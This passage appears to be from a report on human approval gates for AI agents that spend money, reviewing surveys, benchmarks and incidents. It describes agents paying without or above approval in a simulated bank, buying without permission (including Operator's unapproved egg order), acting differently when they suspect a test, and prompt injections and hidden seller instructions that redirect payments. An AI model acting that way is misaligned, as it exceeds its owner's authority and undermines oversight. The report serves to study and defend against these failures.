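That is far below the 37% in the PYMNTS survey who would let an agent authorise payments. The wording could explain much of the difference. Someone could agree to let an agent "authorise payments" while expecting to confirm each one, but "purchases independently" rules that out. The samples also differ, so the two surveys can't show whether people are becoming more or less willing.

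The sponsors also have an interest in the answers. Mastercard sells the identity checks and payment tokens that it recommends as the solution to distrust, and Accenture advises companies on adopting AI. This doesn't make the 9% wrong. A low number helps to sell a product that promises trust, but a company that wants agents to shop more would otherwise have little reason to publish one.

According to Mastercard, agents handle about 0.4% of online purchases worldwide by number and 0.2% by value. The average purchase through an agent is therefore worth about half as much as the average online purchase. This may be because people trust agents with small amounts first, though it could also reflect which shops accept agents.

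The 9% is a share of people and the 0.4% is a share of purchases, so the gap between them doesn't show that people do less than they say. Somebody who lets an agent buy one book a year counts towards the 9% but barely affects the 0.4%. Many people who are willing also have no suitable agent, or use shops that block agents. The 0.4% may also include purchases that a person approved at the end, which the survey question excluded.

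In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) asked 31 people who were new to agents to try two tasks each with OpenAI's Operator or a similar product, Manus. One task was to plan a three-day holiday, including flights and somewhere to stay. Most people completed their tasks and were impressed, but they found that they had to trust the agents before the agents had proved reliable, and that the agents sent too many messages to follow. An approval request among so many messages is easy to miss or to approve without checking.

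These were one-hour sessions with small groups of novices, who didn't have to keep using the agent afterwards. The surveys have a similar limitation, since their questions are mostly about imagined use. Claude Code's records come from people who worked with an agent every day, and many of them chose to stop being asked for approval. Consumers who now say they want to approve every purchase might do the same after a few months.

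Mastercard expects people to hand over dull, repetitive purchases first, such as insurance renewals, subscriptions and groceries. That seems likely, but the risks of these purchases differ widely. A bad grocery order costs one week's shopping, while a bad insurance renewal could go unnoticed until the account holder makes a claim. Willingness to delegate a purchase is therefore a poor measure of how safe it is to skip the approval.

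## Incidents and tests in which agents spent wrongly

The value of a gate depends on how often an agent proposes a payment it shouldn't. The examples so far use an assumed rate of 0.5% of requests. In tests with simulated shops and banks, error rates range from zero to more than half, depending on the model, the sellers' honesty and what the researchers count as an error.

### Poor choices in simulated shops

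For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues from Columbia, Yale and the company MyCustomAI built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They gave an agent a screenshot of the page and recorded which product it chose. Their main tests used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

These models almost always followed simple instructions about budget, colour or brand. They did worse when nobody told them what mattered. Among otherwise identical listings, GPT-4.1 failed to choose a slightly cheaper one about 9% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose one rated 0.1 higher about 29% of the time.

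Position on the page also had a large effect. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of being chosen by Gemini 2.5 Flash from 10% to about 43%. Telling the models to ignore position did little to help.

Approval gates are badly suited to catching these errors. The charge summary shows only the shoes the agent chose, so a person would need to repeat the search to notice the slightly cheaper pair beside them. The losses are also small, since missing a 1% discount on the $120 shoes costs $1.20.

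In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a market simulated by Microsoft, customers' agents ordered meals or hired contractors by exchanging messages with businesses' agents. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all fictional. The simulation scored each order as its value to the customer minus the price the agent paid. That value was twice the average price of the items if the order met every requirement and zero otherwise, so an order that missed any requirement lost the full price.

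The agents rarely compared offers and accepted the first one between 60% and 100% of the time, which gave a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better but later offer. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

Bansal and colleagues also let businesses put false awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Hidden instructions often made GPT-4o and two small open models send every payment to the dishonest business. An approver might not notice, because the restaurant is real, the meal looks right and the price may be reasonable.

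### Sellers who overcharge

Newer models still differ widely. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 of them small budgets to buy financial data from simulated sellers, some of whom were dishonest. The agents paid in USDC, a digital currency worth one dollar a unit. Each model attempted 80 payment tasks once. Of the 960 attempts, 175 (18%) failed, and 119 (12%) included a payment or budget error.

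The most effective trick, asking for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, worked in 52 of 108 cases. Quoting more than the list price worked in 60 of 343. Chen and colleagues recommend hard-coded checks of the agent's receipts and the list price before each payment, which could catch both tricks.

Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 79 of the 80 tasks without a payment or budget error. GPT-6 Luna passed only 2 of the 26 tasks designed around dishonest sellers. Models from the same company can differ just as much: Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay twice, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. The company behind an agent is therefore not a reliable basis for setting a wallet's limits.

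Even the best results don't confirm the 0.5% assumption. A model with no errors in 80 tasks could still have a true error rate of up to about 3.7%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.5% would take about 600 tasks without an error.

The 12% average is also a poor estimate for ordinary shopping, because the researchers planted the traps. If it applied to the $131 shoes, with $15 at risk, asking for approval would save about $0.26 even with a catch rate of 14%, more than the $0.17 it costs in attention. At an error rate of 0.5%, the saving was only a cent. Whether a small purchase is worth an interruption therefore depends heavily on the model and the sellers involved.

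An agent's error rate doesn't measure how much money it loses. In one published example from BlockRun's benchmark, a seller asked for another $0.001 for a document the agent had already bought. Claude Opus 5.5 refused and bought the document elsewhere for $0.010. It passed the test but spent $0.022 in total, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid the seller again and failed, but spent only $0.013. BlockRun also operates the service through which the models ran, so independent tests would be welcome.

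Some overcharging is hard to detect because the seller is genuine. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) simulated 20 kinds of fraud. In six of them the seller was who it claimed to be, so a payee check passes all six. Their fraud detection did no better than chance on eight of the 20 kinds, even though it flagged 6.5% of honest payments.

Asking a person to approve each of these purchases would not be practical. The median payment in the data was $0.007, while one human review cost about a dollar, 143 times as much. Agents that buy data by the request need automatic receipt checks and a budget approved by a human.

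### Payments made before approval

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether agents wait for permission. It gave four recent models 50 tasks in a simulated bank and ran each task eight times per model. In half the tasks, the agent worked with a simulated manager who could change instructions and approve or refuse requests in a queue. The agent had to check that he had approved a payment before making it.

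Rupawalla examined nine of these tasks for payments that broke the approval rules.

| Model | Attempts in which the agent acted | Acted without approval | Paid a different amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 64 | 12 | 5 (too much) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63 | 8 | 5 (too little) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61 | 11 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 67 | 0 | 0 |

Overall, 41 of 255 attempts (16%) broke the rules. In one, the manager had approved only $43,650, but Gemini transferred $51,800 after seeing that a revised request was still pending. In another attempt at the same task, Gemini waited for approval before transferring $51,800.

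These agents could break the rules because they could pay while their requests were pending. The queue showed whether they had permission but didn't hold the money. A wallet that releases a payment credential only after approval would have stopped the 31 unapproved actions, and binding each approval to an amount would have stopped the 10 for the wrong amount. Grok's perfect record is encouraging, but Grok 4.7 also wrote the simulated manager's messages, which may have made them easier for it to follow.

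Even a gate that held the money would have missed other errors. In a task about returned goods, all four models charged the customer the same fees twice, in 27 of 32 attempts overall, usually leaving the customer $344.20 short. In another task, Claude Opus 5.5 overpaid suppliers by $21,320 in five of its eight attempts because it paid the full amount owed instead of one instalment. An approver would catch the overpayment only if the summary compared the payment with the agreed instalment.

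A correct total can hide an error as well. In one task, the agent had to divide $40,000 among three partners. In 15 of 32 attempts, the total was right but the shares were wrong, with one partner receiving $165 too much. A summary that gave only the payees and the total would look correct, and a European authentication code for the batch could still match. A batch summary should therefore list every amount.

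The tasks were difficult, and even the best model fully completed only 55% of those it handled without the manager's help. The figures for a single task measure how consistently a model repeats one mistake, not how often it makes mistakes in general. Rupawalla also found that some agents in early runs suspected they were being tested. Gemini split one $204 refund into two because it believed an evaluator wanted to see two deposits. Agents that change their behavior when they suspect a test may act differently with real customers.

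### Purchases that nobody had authorised

An agent can buy a suitable product at a fair price and still exceed its authority. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) tested this with 270 invented purchases of clothes and hotel rooms. Fifteen people read a shopper's profile, imagined being that shopper and chose whether the agent could buy automatically, had to ask first or could not buy.

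The researchers then gave similar information to 16 models and told them that the user had delegated the purchase and wanted messages only when truly necessary. The models bought without asking in 39% to 87% of the cases where a person had withheld that permission. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, and Qwen3-Next-80B was among the highest.

When the product suited the shopper, the price was normal and returns were possible, people still wouldn't let the agent buy automatically in 37 of 63 judgments. This agrees with the surveys in which few consumers were open to autonomous purchases.

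A stated price limit worked much better. When the price was 20% above the shopper's limit, the models bought the product only 0.4% of the time. Whether the product could be returned affected their choices much less. Under the more permissive instructions, most models also bought final-sale items. A wallet should therefore turn a user's wishes into numbers where it can and ask the user before buying anything marked "no returns".

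Of the purchases the models made when product information was missing or contradictory, 60% also came after the model itself had reported the problem. A separate model that checked only this information stopped all such purchases. It would have asked for confirmation 181 times, compared with 657 under a policy of always asking. This result probably overstates how well the checker works, because the researchers had deliberately left the information out of the cases.

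The 39% to 87% range reflects the instructions as well as the models. When the user told them to buy only if certain and otherwise ask, all the models nearly always held off buying on weak information. The human judgments are also uncertain, since people were playing a role and often disagreed with each other. The results still suggest that an agent's default instructions deserve as much testing as the approval screen.

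Asking users for approval more often helps only if they refuse unwanted actions. In an experiment where users wrote their own permission rules, they approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*).

### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Unlike those tests, one that Anthropic commissioned from the testing company Trajectory Labs focused on outsiders who try to take control of an agent. It covered the versions of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, available on 17 July 2026. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 prompt-injection scenarios and ran each one 10 times. A successful attack could have led to financial fraud, stolen data or stolen passwords.

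| System | Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode, with an automated check | 0% |
| The same Claude models | No permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Auto-review, with an automated check | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Full Access | 19.03% |

The automated check cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by about two-thirds. Claude's auto mode could reduce them only slightly, because the models resisted almost every attack without it. The 0.09% rate is consistent with two successes in 2,160 attempts.

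All 720 attacks on each model failed, but they covered only 72 separate scenarios, each repeated 10 times. The zero success rate is therefore less certain than it would be with 720 different scenarios, and attacks could still work in up to about 4% of similar scenarios.

Anthropic doesn't give a separate rate for financial fraud, so the results don't measure how often an attack would lead to a payment. The evaluation also left out human approval, so it didn't measure how much a person would add to the automated check. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, without the protections in Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser extensions. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

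The attacks didn't adapt to each system either. Trajectory Labs developed them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a real attacker could keep adjusting an attack until it worked on the current one. In a separate test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built attacks specifically to find weaknesses in auto mode's check. The check still missed 7% of them after Anthropic strengthened it. Those attacks involved coding work instead of payments, but a wallet's automated check would also face attackers looking for its weaknesses.

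### Eggs that nobody approved

In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Operator bought a dozen through the delivery service Instacart for $31.43 without asking him. OpenAI had said that Operator should ask for approval before placing an order.

The gate failed here because it depended on the model to pause. Fowler's card was already on file with Instacart, so nothing else could stop the purchase. He saw no charge summary and gave no second factor. An expiry on approvals would not have helped, since there was no approval.

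A wallet that withheld the card number until Fowler approved the charge would have stopped the order. A grocery budget might not have, because a limit of $50 a week for food would have allowed the $31.43 charge even though Fowler had asked the agent only to search. The wallet would need to record whether the user asked for a search or a purchase, which is another reason to show the user's original words.

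### A false display at Bybit

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit required several authorised people to sign large transfers, and they signed this one. According to Bybit, their screens showed what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own wallets. Investigators found that the thieves had tampered with the wallet software Bybit used, so the signers approved a different transaction from the one on the screen.

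The second factor worked in the narrow sense that the right people used the right keys, but the display showed them false information. Additional signers gave little protection because they relied on the same information. A time limit wouldn't have helped either, because they approved the false transaction while it was current.

No AI agent took part in the Bybit theft, and few households face attackers with those resources. Approvals for agent payments still need a trusted display, because an agent that could change the approval screen would put its owner in the same position as Bybit's signers. A second approver for large transfers helps only if they check the payee on a separate device and against a separate source.

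### An employee who finally tapped yes

In September 2022, an attacker got into Uber's internal systems through an outside contractor's account. Uber said the attacker had probably bought the contractor's password and then tried repeatedly to sign in, which sent the contractor an approval request each time. The contractor refused at first but eventually accepted one. Uber reported that the attacker had taken internal messages and some invoice information, but it didn't report a stolen payment.

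The second factor failed because one tap was enough to approve a request and refusals didn't stop further requests. If a person has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each request, the chance that they accept at least one of 20 is 64%. That assumes their attention stays constant, and annoyance could easily raise the risk.

An agent can cause the same problem without any attacker. If an account holder refuses a purchase, an agent that treats the refusal as an obstacle may resubmit the request with a different explanation or a slightly lower price. Some repeats are legitimate, such as a new request after the shop corrects the shipping charge. A wallet could allow those but block other requests for the same payee and item for a day unless the account holder asks for one, and fixed code should enforce the block.

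The contractor was responding to sign-in requests, which gave less information than a good charge summary would. A clear payee and amount might have made the requests easier to refuse, but a person who wants their phone to stop buzzing may not read those details.

### What case reports leave out

Case reports can show how a gate failed, but we can't use them to estimate how often gates fail. Ten reported incidents would mean a rate of 0.1% if agents had made 10,000 purchases, but 0.001% if they had made a million. Reporters don't know the number of purchases, and wallet companies rarely publish it.

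A survey by Mao and colleagues classifies attacks on agents that control money, but its main evidence table puts confirmed incidents in the same column as experiments and demonstrations. The table is useful for finding out what can go wrong, but adding up its entries wouldn't give the number of victims.

The cases that reach the public are also unusual. Bybit's loss was too large to hide. The egg purchase became news because a columnist was testing the product, while most customers would have complained to the shop or kept the eggs. Small subscriptions that nobody notices go unreported. Companies may also refund customers privately, which keeps the case out of the public record.

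Successful refusals are even harder to find. Suppose one wallet receives 1,000 bad requests and its customers refuse 750 of them, while another receives 250 and its customers refuse none. Both wallets make 250 bad payments, so counting only the losses would make their approval gates look equally effective, even though only the first gate stopped any.

Wallet companies could allow these comparisons by publishing how many requests agents submit, how many customers refuse, and how many approved payments customers later dispute. Customers sometimes refuse a good request because they have changed their minds. To separate these refusals from agents' mistakes, the wallet could ask for a reason with one optional tap, such as "wrong item", "wrong price" or "no longer want it".
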